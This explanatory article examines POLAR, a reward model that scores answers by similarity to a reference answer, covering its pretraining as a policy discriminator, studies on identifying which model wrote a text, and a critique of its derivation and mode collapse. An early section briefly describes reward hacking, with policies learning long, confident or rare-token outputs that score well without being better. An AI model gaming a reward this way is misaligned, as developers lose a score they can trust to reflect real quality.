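# Reward Models That Score Similarity to a Reference: POLAR and Its Alternatives

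## Reward models, policies and the two meanings of "reference"

A reward model is a model that gives an answer a numerical score. Developers use reward models to train language models through reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most reward models score how good an answer is on its own, but POLAR scores how close it is to an example answer supplied beforehand.

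*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues) introduced POLAR, short for Policy Discriminative Learning, in July 2025. The paper came from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, and NeurIPS accepted it that September. InternLM's release page, *POLAR*, has the code and models under the Apache 2.0 licence. POLAR is built from a model in InternLM, the laboratory's series of open language models. It comes in two sizes, with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, and each size has two versions. The "Base" version has only been pretrained to tell whether two texts came from the same language model. The ready-to-use version has also been trained on answers that people ranked.

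*Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shares POLAR's name but describes an unrelated system that is not a reward model. The software runs AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, and records their exchanges as training data for reinforcement learning.

### How a reward changes a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. So for any given prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over answers, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning. Two different language models are two policies. The policy in training is the one developers are trying to improve.

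A trajectory is one complete output sampled from a policy for a prompt. The term comes from problems with many steps. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the example of a thermostat that repeatedly reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off; the trajectory is the whole sequence. When a language model answers a single prompt, the sequence has one step. The prompt is the situation, and the entire answer is the action, which is scored once, at the end. In this setting, "answer" can usually replace "trajectory".

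The adjustment multiplies two quantities, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*. The first is the direction to move the parameters to make a given answer more likely. The second is a number for how good the answer was, and the answer becomes more likely if this number is positive and less likely if it is negative. Many algorithms measure how good an answer was against the average reward of the policy's answers, so an answer with a reward of −1 can still become more likely if the policy's other answers to the same prompt earn −9. The algorithm repeats the adjustment over thousands of batches of prompts or more.

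This loop runs the same way whatever produces the score, so it optimizes a flawed score as thoroughly as a sound one. Lambert gives examples of policies that learned to write long, confident answers that scored well without being more helpful, and of policies that repeated rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model favoured them. When a policy raises its score without getting better at what the score was meant to measure, it is usually called reward hacking.

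### From human choices to scores

To build an ordinary reward model, developers collect comparisons. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 then links these choices to scores. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

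Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The reward model is normally a language model with an added layer that outputs one number. For each labelled pair, the Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the scores in the first case and narrowing or reversing it in the second.

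Only the difference between the two scores affects the probability, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, as do −8 and −9. A negative reward therefore does not by itself mark an answer as bad. The model also cannot represent circular preferences. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores will reproduce their choices. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, lists circular preferences among the weaknesses of preference data, along with preferences that drift during labelling and the reduction of many separate qualities to one number.

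POLAR keeps the Bradley-Terry loss. What differs is the input to the score, which in POLAR's case includes an example answer.

### Three ways to reward an answer about strawberries

Language models were for a while notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". There are at least three ways to reward an answer to the question of how many the word contains.

An absolute reward model scores each answer by itself, using only the prompt and the answer, though the zero point of its scale is still arbitrary for the reason just given. It is trained on human comparisons, so it should give higher scores to the kinds of answers annotators preferred, but it isn't given the correct count. If it can't identify "three" as correct, it may well score a fluent wrong answer above a clumsy right one. Dou and colleagues object that human comparisons are expensive, that annotators apply different standards,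 and that the resulting models often do poorly on material unlike their training data.

A rule needs no such judgement. A few lines of code extract the final number from the policy's response, compare it with the stored correct answer, 3, and return 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. This works very well for mathematics, and for computer programs, where the code can run tests on what the policy wrote. But it checks only the result, and for writing or translation there is usually no sensible rule to write.

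The third way is to store a whole example answer, called the reference answer, and reward closeness to it. Dou and colleagues call reinforcement learning that scores each answer against a reference "reinforcement fine-tuning". Their paper and InternLM's release page both give scores from the 7-billion-parameter POLAR for the strawberry question, but with different reference answers. The paper's reference is a single short sentence stating that there are 3 r's in the word. The release page's reference begins with the same sentence and then spells the word out letter by letter. The table compares three answers and includes the reward that a simple rule would give each one.

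| Answer | Rule | POLAR, short reference | POLAR, long reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence, giving 3 | 1 | 0.69 | −6.71 |
| Spells the word out, counts 3 (wording differs slightly between the two sources) | 1 | −6.48 | −2.01 |
| One short sentence, giving 2 | 0 | −9.52 | −10.82 |

The POLAR scores are best compared within each column, because POLAR's training only compares answers that share a reference. The wrong answer comes last in both columns, but the order of the two correct answers changes. The short sentence scores higher against the short reference, and the spelled-out count scores higher against the long one. The rule gives both the same reward. Closeness to the reference therefore depends on more than correctness, and the effect can be large. In the short-reference column, the two correct answers are 7.2 points apart, while the spelled-out correct answer is only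 3.0 points from the wrong one. Part of the 7.2 comes from the short sentence being an exact copy of the reference, but a reworded short answer that also gives 3 still scores −1.34. The paper and the release page together print scores for only three prompts (the other two ask for the capital of China and for a witty summary of the novel *Dune*). POLAR's developers chose these as illustrations, so they cannot show how often correct answers get such different scores.

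The distinction between a rule and a reference answer is blurry. A rule for the strawberry question also relies on a stored answer, but uses only the number from it. Answer verifiers, which are models that judge whether a freely worded answer agrees with a stored one, fall between the two.

### The starting policy and the reference answer

Much writing on reinforcement learning already uses "reference" for something else, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Before training begins, developers save a frozen copy of the policy. Lambert, like many others, calls it the reference model; other texts say "reference policy". "Starting policy" is a plainer name. Its job is to limit how far training can move. With a learned reward model, the training algorithm typically maximises

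average reward − β × KL(policy in training ‖ starting policy),

where β is a number that the developers choose and KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

The KL divergence is an average over the answers that the first policy writes. Each answer contributes the logarithm of its probability under the first policy divided by its probability under the second. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

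Suppose the starting policy answers the strawberry question with "three" half the time and "two" the other half, and that after some training the policy says "three" 90% of the time. Then the divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37.

The KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting policy to the trained one, is 0.51. Because the two directions give different values, KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, although people in the field often call it one.

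If "three" earns a reward of 1 and "two" earns 0, the shift raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9. When β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.04, so the shift is clearly worth making. When β is 2, the penalty is 0.74, and the reward minus the penalty is only 0.16. That is less than the 0.5 the policy would earn without shifting, so training would settle on a smaller shift. The penalty is especially large when a policy puts much of its probability on answers that the starting policy would almost never write, and the strange outputs that come with reward hacking are often of that kind.

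Lambert reports that most training with human feedback still used this penalty in 2026. It is no longer universal in other kinds of training. Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists recent agent-training recipes that omit the penalty, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and links its shrinking role to rule-checked rewards being much harder to exploit than reward models. POLAR is a reward model, and Dou and colleagues' argument for it starts from the objective that includes the penalty.

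The reference answer is a single text that serves as a target for training, while the starting policy is the distribution over texts from which training begins. The reference answer affects training through the reward, and the starting policy through the penalty. An absolute reward model with a KL penalty uses no reference answer, and a developer could train with POLAR and no penalty by setting β to zero. When training uses both the reference answer and the penalty, they often work against each other. In the strawberry example, the penalty favours staying at fifty-fifty, while a reference answer of "three" rewards moving away from it.

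Dou and colleagues treat the reference answer as a sample from a target policy, meaning the policy whose behaviour the developers want. Sometimes that policy exists, as when a stronger language model writes the references. When a person writes them, the target policy is more of an idealisation, the distribution of answers that this person, or someone with the same standards, would give. In both cases, a single sample doesn't fully determine the policy. A reference that gives the answer "three" in one short sentence establishes the count, but not whether the target policy would always be so brief or would spell the word out one time in three. The scores in the table depend on that kind of difference.

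## How POLAR is trained to tell policies apart

A reference answer is only one sample from the target policy, so any reward for closeness to that policy has to come from comparing single texts. POLAR's pretraining trains a model, called a policy discriminator, to make this comparison. The model reads two continuations of the same passage and learns to give a higher score when the same language model wrote both. Nobody has to judge which text is better, because the researchers already know which model wrote each one.

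Dou and colleagues also have a more principled reason for choosing this task, which is that recognising which policy wrote an answer doesn't favour any one criterion for ranking answers. They point out that such criteria often have opposites. One person may want long answers and another short ones, and a reward model pretrained to prefer long answers would be a poor starting point for someone who wants short ones. They hope the task can do for reward models what next-word prediction did for language models, which first learn one general task from huge amounts of unlabelled text and specialise afterwards.

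### One training example

Each training example starts with a document from a language-model pretraining corpus. The first 1 to 1,024 tokens of the document become the prompt. Two different policies, A and B, are drawn at random from a pool. A continues the prompt twice and B once, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per continuation. One of A's continuations, A₁, serves as the reference. The candidates are A's other continuation, A₂, and B's continuation, B₁.

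POLAR scores the two candidates separately. For each one, it reads a single sequence made up of the prompt, the reference, a separator, the prompt again, the candidate, and a special token that marks the end. The score, r, comes from the model's internal state at that token. By then the model has processed both the reference and the candidate, so it can compare them in detail.

The pretraining loss for the example is

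loss = −log sigmoid( r(prompt, A₁, A₂) − r(prompt, A₁, B₁) ).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but the preferred candidate is the one from the same policy as the reference, rather than the one an annotator chose. If A₂ scores 1.0 and B₁ scores −0.5, the difference is 1.5, sigmoid(1.5) is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70. A trained model should average below 0.69, which is the loss on every example for a model that gives all candidates the same score.

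The prompts make topic a weak clue to which policy wrote a text. Almost anything can follow a one-token prompt such as "The", so policy A's two continuations may well be about different things. A thousand-token prompt keeps every policy on much the same subject. In both cases the model has to rely on something else that A's texts have in common.

### The pool and its texts

The pool contains 184 policies. Of these, 53 are open base models, trained only to continue text, and 53 are chat models, trained further to follow instructions. The remaining 78 are checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) of a single model, InternLM3-8B-base. The base and chat models belong to the Llama, Qwen, Yi, ChatGLM, DeepSeek, Gemma and InternLM series. Most of the base models with a stated size have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters.

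The base models and checkpoints generated 3.56 trillion of the 3.60 trillion tokens of training text. The chat models generated the other 0.04 trillion by answering prompts from instruction datasets. So about 99% of the pretraining data consists of continued documents, although POLAR is eventually used to compare answers to requests.

The pool is also weighted towards POLAR's own laboratory, which produced 88 of the 131 base policies, or two thirds. These are ten of the 53 base models, all from the InternLM series, and 78 training checkpoints. If the software draws every base policy equally often, about 35% of the pairs consist of two checkpoints from the same training run. Dou and colleagues added the checkpoints to make the pool more diverse, and an early checkpoint writes very differently from a late one, but neighbouring checkpoints must be nearly indistinguishable.

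The sampling settings affect how well a policy's texts reflect the policy. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Dou and colleagues found that a low temperature left too little contrast for training and that a high one distorted the policies. They chose 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They then limited the choice of each token to the 50 most likely, and within those to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least 90%.

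Some policies got stuck repeating the same passage. Dou and colleagues shortened these repetitions but kept enough to show that the policy was prone to looping. This makes sense because the dataset is about authorship rather than quality, and a tendency to loop helps identify the policy that wrote a text. They also trimmed unfinished endings so that each text would be complete.

Pretraining starts from an InternLM2.5 language model and makes one pass through the data. The 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR trained on 0.94 trillion tokens for 57 hours on 320 Nvidia H800 GPUs, or about 18,000 GPU-hours. The 7-billion-parameter version trained on all 3.6 trillion tokens for 175 hours on 912 GPUs, or about 160,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning on human rankings then takes about half an hour on 16 GPUs or fewer. These figures exclude generating the training texts, which Dou and colleagues expect to cost considerably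 more than preparing ordinary pretraining data if they scale the method up.

### What a perfect discriminator would output

Dou and colleagues describe the pretrained score as an estimate of how far apart two policies are. A standard result about contrastive learning, which trains models to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, gives a more exact description of the score. The derivation below applies that result to POLAR and does not come from their paper.

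Take a reference and two candidates, c and d, exactly one of which has the same author as the reference. The loss is lowest when sigmoid(r(c) − r(d)) equals the true probability that c is the match. If c and d are independent clues, the odds in favour of c are

[P(c | same author) × P(d | different author)] / [P(d | same author) × P(c | different author)].

The logarithm of these odds splits into one part for c and one for d. Up to a constant, the ideal score of any candidate is therefore

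log [ P(candidate | same author as the reference) / P(candidate | a different author from the pool) ].

The score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the candidate is to come from the model that wrote the reference than from another model in the pool.

Suppose the pool has two policies. Policy A answers a question with X 80% of the time and Y 20% of the time, while policy B answers X 30% of the time and Y 70%. The reference is X. The discriminator isn't given the reference's author, but A is more likely to have written it, with a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73.

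If the candidate has the same author as the reference, the probability that it is X is 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3 = 0.664. If it has a different author, the probability is 0.73 × 0.3 + 0.27 × 0.8 = 0.436. (Both results were calculated before rounding 0.73 and 0.27.) So the score of X is ln(0.664 / 0.436), or about +0.42. The same calculation for Y gives ln(0.336 / 0.564), or about −0.52.

With only two policies, these numbers do not quite minimise POLAR's loss. The policy that did not write the reference must have written the mismatched candidate, so the two candidates are not independent evidence, and the best gap between the scores is 0.77 instead of 0.94. The difference shrinks as the pool of policies grows.

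If B instead answers X only 5% of the time, while A stays the same and the reference and candidate are both still X, the candidate's score rises from +0.42 to +2.08, because X is now much better evidence that A wrote both. If B behaved exactly like A, every score would be zero. The ideal score therefore depends on which other policy might have written the candidate, so it isn't a fixed distance between two texts or even between two policies.

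The score also doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. In the original example, a reference of Y and a candidate of Y score +0.64, more than the +0.42 for two X's, because Y separates the two policies more sharply. If X is the correct answer, two matching mistakes score higher than two matching correct answers. A correct answer that every model in the pool always gives would not affect the score at all, while a mistake that only one model makes would be an excellent sign of which model wrote the answer.

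It is hard to tell which policy wrote a one-word answer, but much easier with a longer text, because a text's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities and small differences between policies add up. If each token's natural log-probability is on average 0.01 higher under the policy that wrote the text than under a rival, the difference over 500 tokens is 5, which means odds of about 150 to 1. A discriminator would need to know every policy's probabilities to use all of this evidence, whereas POLAR relies on patterns it has learned.

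Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in their conference slides for *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, present the method as separating the training objective from subjective preferences. That fairly describes the labels, which record which policy wrote each text. It is less convincing for the objective as a whole, because someone chose the pool of policies, and the pool determines which differences between texts are worth learning. A pool of polite and rude versions of one model would train the discriminator to detect politeness. POLAR's pool mostly trains it to distinguish one open base model, or one stage of InternLM3's training, from another.

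The pool also contains no people and no closed models such as GPT-4o, although both may supply references later. POLAR then has to generalise to sources that were absent from pretraining. Older imitation methods such as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) avoid this problem by training a discriminator on the target's own examples.

### How recognisable language models are

The task is feasible because language models write differently from one another. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 texts from each of several models and tested it on another 1,000 from each. When choosing among ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, the classifier identified the model that wrote a text 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

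Another of their experiments is much closer to POLAR's pretraining. Four base models of similar size, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, continued passages of web text. The classifier identified the right model 87.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The hardest pair was Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both in POLAR's pool, which the classifier told apart 81.7% of the time.

Sun and colleagues altered the texts and retrained the classifier on each altered version to find out which cues it used. They used GPT-4o mini to do the rewriting.

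| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models (guessing: 20%) | Four base models (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Same, with the words shuffled | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Same, with the letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only, words masked | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
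| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 44.7% |

When a text's words are shuffled, which destroys any argument it contains, the classifier still identifies the right base model about two-thirds of the time. Much of the evidence for authorship therefore comes from how often a model uses particular words, including very common ones. Claude, for example, used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other chat models. A discriminator can often use such clues to tell models apart without following a text's reasoning, let alone checking it. This does not prove that POLAR relies on them, but its pretraining loss rewards doing so.

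Sun and colleagues conclude from the results for paraphrases and translations that both word choice and content help identify a model. For example, ChatGPT tended to explain at length, while Claude kept to the main points. However, some of the original wording may survive a paraphrase. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, ran a stricter test with eight models from different families. Their classifier was right 81% of the time on the original answers, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It was still right 56% of the time after the answers were fully paraphrased and stripped of their opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation. Word choice was the strongest single cue in both cases.

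One of their side experiments fits the argument about the pool. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a classifier using only the embeddings correctly identified the model that wrote an answer 66% of the time. When they subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' answers to the same prompt, accuracy rose to 84%. How an answer differs from those other models would give identifies the model that wrote it. The ideal discriminator's score involves the same kind of comparison, because it divides by the probability of a different author.

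Accuracy falls quickly as the candidates become more alike. Modarres and colleagues could tell pairs of Llama models apart only 61% to 72% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, Sun and colleagues' classifier reached 59.8%, against 25% for guessing, and the 14-billion and 32-billion versions were especially hard to separate. When one model wrote all the texts and only the sampling method varied, accuracy was no higher than 60% for any pair of methods, against 50% for guessing. Changing the sampling method technically makes a different policy, but a discriminator can barely detect the difference. POLAR's pool has many closely related models, with 22 Qwen models among the 53 base models alone, so many of its training pairs must be similarly hard to tell apart.

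Even so, closely related policies can differ, sometimes in meaningless ways. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes research in which models trained on identical data still developed identifiable "natural fingerprints" because of randomness in training. POLAR's pretraining gives such differences as much weight as any others, although nobody would want a model to be rewarded for reproducing them.

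Training on another model's output, by contrast, makes models harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, and the accuracy of telling the two apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) may show the same effect in released models. Desai and colleagues asked frontier models to name the laboratory behind a single text, with no list of candidates and no sample texts. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for eight other laboratories, accuracy was at most 35%. Texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 were usually mistaken for Claude's, and Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation (training on a stronger model's output) may be the reason.

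This is a problem for a reward based on authorship, because a model that has learned another model's style will look similar to it, whether or not it is as accurate.

These studies show that the signal exists, but their percentages don't estimate POLAR's accuracy. Sun's and Modarres's classifiers chose from a fixed list of models after training on many texts by each. POLAR gets one reference and has to decide whether a second text has the same author, even if it has no other text by that author. Desai and colleagues' experiment also works from a single text, but it relies on what the frontier models had already learned about the possible authors.

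### What larger discriminators gain

To see how the pretraining task responds to scale, Dou and colleagues trained five reward models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens. They measured the loss on held-out examples and fitted two curves:

L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425) and L = 2.4 × C^(−0.0342),

where N is the number of parameters and C is the amount of computation, spent as efficiently as possible. Both curves fit closely, with R² values of 0.989 and 0.991 (1 would be a perfect fit).

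Because the exponents are small, ten times the parameters cuts the loss by only about 9% (10^(−0.0425) = 0.907), and ten times the computation cuts it by about 8%. According to the first curve, a twentyfold increase in parameters, from 50 million to 1 billion, lowers the loss from 0.42 to 0.37. This raises the probability that the model typically gives the correct pairing (the geometric mean) from about 65% to about 69%.

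No model can eliminate all of the remaining loss. In the example with X and Y, even a perfect discriminator has an average loss of about 0.64, barely better than the 0.69 for guessing, because both policies give both answers. Longer texts make policies much easier to tell apart, but some uncertainty will always remain when policies write almost identically. The fitted curves don't account for this minimum loss and would eventually reach zero, so they can't hold indefinitely. The released 7-billion-parameter POLAR is already seven times as large as the largest model in the fit.

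In their abstract, Dou and colleagues describe the result as a power law between computation and "performance", which here means success at matching responses from the same policy. None of the five models in the fit served as a reward for training a policy, so the curves do not show how much better a reward gets when the loss falls by 9%. If part of that drop came from telling neighbouring InternLM3 checkpoints apart, it might help very little in training an assistant.

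## Does rewarding closeness lead to the target policy?

POLAR's pretraining produces a score that tends to be higher when two texts come from the same policy. Training a policy to raise this score won't necessarily bring it closer to the policy that wrote the references, though Dou and colleagues argue that it will. They start from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, show that its reward amounts to a ratio between two policies, and conclude that a measure of distance between policies can replace the reward. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, as we can see with a target policy that has just two answers.

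### From the penalty to a ratio

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy in training gives answer y, π_init(y) the starting policy's probability of the same answer, and r(y) the reward. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which as a single sum over all possible answers is

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_init(y) ) ].

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

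J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[ π(y) / ( π_init(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ].

The lower part of this fraction is almost a policy. It gives every answer a positive weight, but the weights don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a proper policy:

π*(y) = π_init(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Putting π* into the previous line gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, so J is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which is when π equals π*. This best policy under the penalty, π*, multiplies each of the starting policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* proposes treating the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

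In the strawberry example, the starting policy answers "two" and "three" equally often, and the reward is 1 for "three" and 0 for "two". With β at 2, the factor for "three" is exp(0.5), or 1.65, and the factor for "two" is 1, so the best policy answers "three" 62% of the time. With β at 0.1, the factor for "three" is about 22,000, so the best policy almost never answers "two".

Rearranging the formula for π* gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

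r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / π_init(y) ) + β ln Z.

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt. In the example with β at 2, the logarithmic term is 0.44 for "three" and −0.56 for "two". These are 1 apart, like the original rewards, so they lead to the same policy.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) made this identity well known by using it to train language models on human preferences without a separate reward model. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only differences between rewards, so Z cancels. The paper also proves that rewards differing only by a constant for each prompt have the same optimal policy, and that exactly one reward in each such family is a pure log-ratio. The proof fixes β and assumes that the starting policy gives every answer some probability. The paper credits earlier work for the formula for π*, including a 2007 paper by Peters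 and Schaal on control.

The remaining piece of algebra averages the reward over the answers that π* gives. By the definition of KL divergence,

average reward under π* = β KL(π* ‖ π_init) + β ln Z.

### From the ratio to a distance

Dou and colleagues use this average to motivate replacing the reward with a measure of the difference between policies. They treat the references as samples from π*, so they take the optimal policy to be the target policy.

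However, the average is a single number for the whole prompt, while reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer. Many different scoring rules also share the same average. KL(π* ‖ π_init) stays constant during training because both of its policies are fixed beforehand. Training should reduce the distance from the policy being trained to the target policy, but the formula doesn't include that distance.

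The log-ratio scores each answer on its own, but POLAR also needs a reference answer, because the reference is its only information about the target policy.

The ideal discriminator of the previous section connects the two better. If the reference were enough to identify its author with certainty, the ideal score would be the logarithm of the target's probability of an answer divided by the pool's. If the pool also had the same distribution of answers as the starting policy, the score would be the log-ratio from the derivation, and training with β at 1 would lead exactly to the target. But at β = 0.1, with a target that gives one answer 60% of the time and a starting policy that gives it 50%, training would push that answer to 98%. To reach the target, the reward has to be scaled in proportion to β, but POLAR's pretraining loss sets the scale of its scores independently of β. In practice,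 the pool also doesn't match the starting policy, and one text is rarely enough to identify its author with certainty.

The equation for the difference between the policy in training and the target also has the wrong sign. Dou and colleagues define this difference as the average POLAR score, over answers from one policy and references from the other. But the score rises with similarity, so the "difference" grows as the policies become more alike. They correctly write in their prose that a smaller difference earns a larger reward, and a minus sign would fix the equation. It would not guarantee that the difference is smallest when the two policies are equal, which any measure of distance requires.

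### A target with two answers

Suppose that a prompt has two good answers, A and B, and that the target policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. They could be the spellings "grey" and "gray". The score is 1 if the policy's answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. A policy that answers A with probability q earns, on average,

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

When q = 0.6, a policy identical to the target earns an average reward of 0.52, while a policy that always answers A earns 0.60. Maximizing average closeness to the target therefore doesn't lead to the target policy.

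In general, each possible answer has an average score against the target's references. A policy's expected score is a weighted average of these scores, so it can't exceed the largest. Always giving the highest-scoring answer therefore does at least as well as any mixture. With a graded score, that answer may be one the target never gives. If a compromise answer C scored 0.7 against both A and B, the best policy would always answer C.

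*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) makes the same argument about evaluation. If researchers rate a model by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, a model that is certain of the most frequent outcome gets the top rating.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the policy to copy the references word by word, doesn't have this flaw. Lambert explains that it minimises the KL divergence from the target to the policy, which penalises the policy for giving too little probability to anything the target does. With enough fresh references, its loss is lowest at q = 0.6.

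With the KL penalty, the collapse is only partial. A's average score is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, so by the formula for π*, training multiplies the starting odds of A by exp(0.2/β). If the policy starts at fifty-fifty and β is 0.1, it ends up answering A 88% of the time. The table gives the result for other values of β, and for a second target that answers A 90% of the time.

| β | Final share of A, target 60% | Final share of A, target 90% |
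|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 69% |
| 0.49 | 60% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With β at 0.49, the policy happens to match the first target but falls short of the second. Developers use one β for all prompts, so they can't tune it to each one. The penalty also doesn't depend on the target. If the policy already matched the first target before training, with A at 60%, training with β at 0.1 would move it away by raising A to 92%.

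Researchers disagree about how reliably the penalty prevents such narrowing. Rafailov and colleagues list preserving diversity among its purposes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward. On this account, the penalty counteracts the collapse without removing its cause, and works well only after careful tuning. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that when the penalty is weak, even the optimal policy often concentrates on few answers, whichever direction of KL divergence developers choose. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs a policy's distance from its starting point.

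Most of the measurements come from training with rule-checked rewards. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that the usual penalty left models with a single style of solution, while a penalty in the opposite direction preserved several. Models trained with the usual penalty, or none, also became less likely to solve a problem at least once in k attempts. This seems to conflict with GX-Chen and colleagues' argument, although the two are compatible if the opposite penalty was strong enough. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling throughout training without a penalty, and that the penalty preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy. These experiments don't involve POLAR, but the pressure towards less diversity that they measure comes from maximising an average score, which POLAR's users also do.

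### Subtracting the policy's similarity to itself

The collapse has a known remedy, which is to reward similarity to the target and charge the policy for similarity to itself. In the two-answer example, two independent answers from the policy match with probability q² + (1 − q)². Twice the match with the target minus the match with itself is

2(0.4 + 0.2q) − [q² + (1 − q)²] = 0.52 − 2(q − 0.6)².

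This is highest when q matches the target's 0.6, where it equals 0.52. A policy that always answers A now scores only 0.20.

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* gives the general result that this quantity, the expected Brier score (which dates from 1950), is highest only when the policy's probabilities equal the target's, for any set of distinct answers. When answers can be more or less alike, statisticians use energy distance, which compares the average distance between samples from the two policies with the average distance between samples from the same policy. *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (2025) credits Székely and Rizzo with the proof that energy distance is zero only when the distributions are equal. The proof doesn't hold for every measure of distance. With squared distances, for example, the result is zero whenever the two distributions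 have the same mean, even if they otherwise differ.

The subtraction is easy to turn into a reward. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's reward is its similarity to the reference minus its average similarity to the other answers. If the policy in the example has drifted to answering A 90% of the time, A gets an average reward of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 and B gets 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3, so training makes B more frequent. At q = 0.6, both rewards average zero and training no longer shifts the policy.

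The KL penalty works partly like the subtracted reward. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out that the penalty can be written as part of the reward, where it favours answers that are likely under the starting policy and unlikely under the current one. Both discourage a policy from repeating what it already says too often, but training on the penalty alone settles at the starting policy, while training on the subtracted reward settles at the target.

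*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of reward on language models. A frozen copy of the starting model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called features, and similarity is the overlap between two such lists. In effect, the reward matches the average features of the policy's answers to those of the references, so it has the same weakness as squared distances. Matching averages guarantees matching policies only if the features are rich enough, and Jelassi and colleagues hypothesize that theirs come close.

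In one comparison, they trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to translate. They rewarded one version for its BLEU score, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. This is a closeness reward with nothing subtracted. The table shows the average BLEU of a single translation and of the best of 16.

| Training | One translation | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
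| None (base model) | 0.124 | 0.231 |
| Copying the references | 0.172 | 0.280 |
| Reward for BLEU | 0.194 | 0.248 |
| Feature similarity, self-similarity subtracted | 0.194 | 0.283 |

The two rewarded models perform equally well on a single attempt. With fifteen more attempts, however, the BLEU-trained model improves by only 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the model with the subtraction and 0.108 for the one that copied. Extra attempts help less when they are alike, so this looks very much like the narrowing in the two-answer example. The BLEU-trained model also became worse than the base model at predicting held-out human translations, while the model with the subtraction improved. The comparison isn't clean, because the two rewards differ in how they measure similarity as well as in the subtraction.

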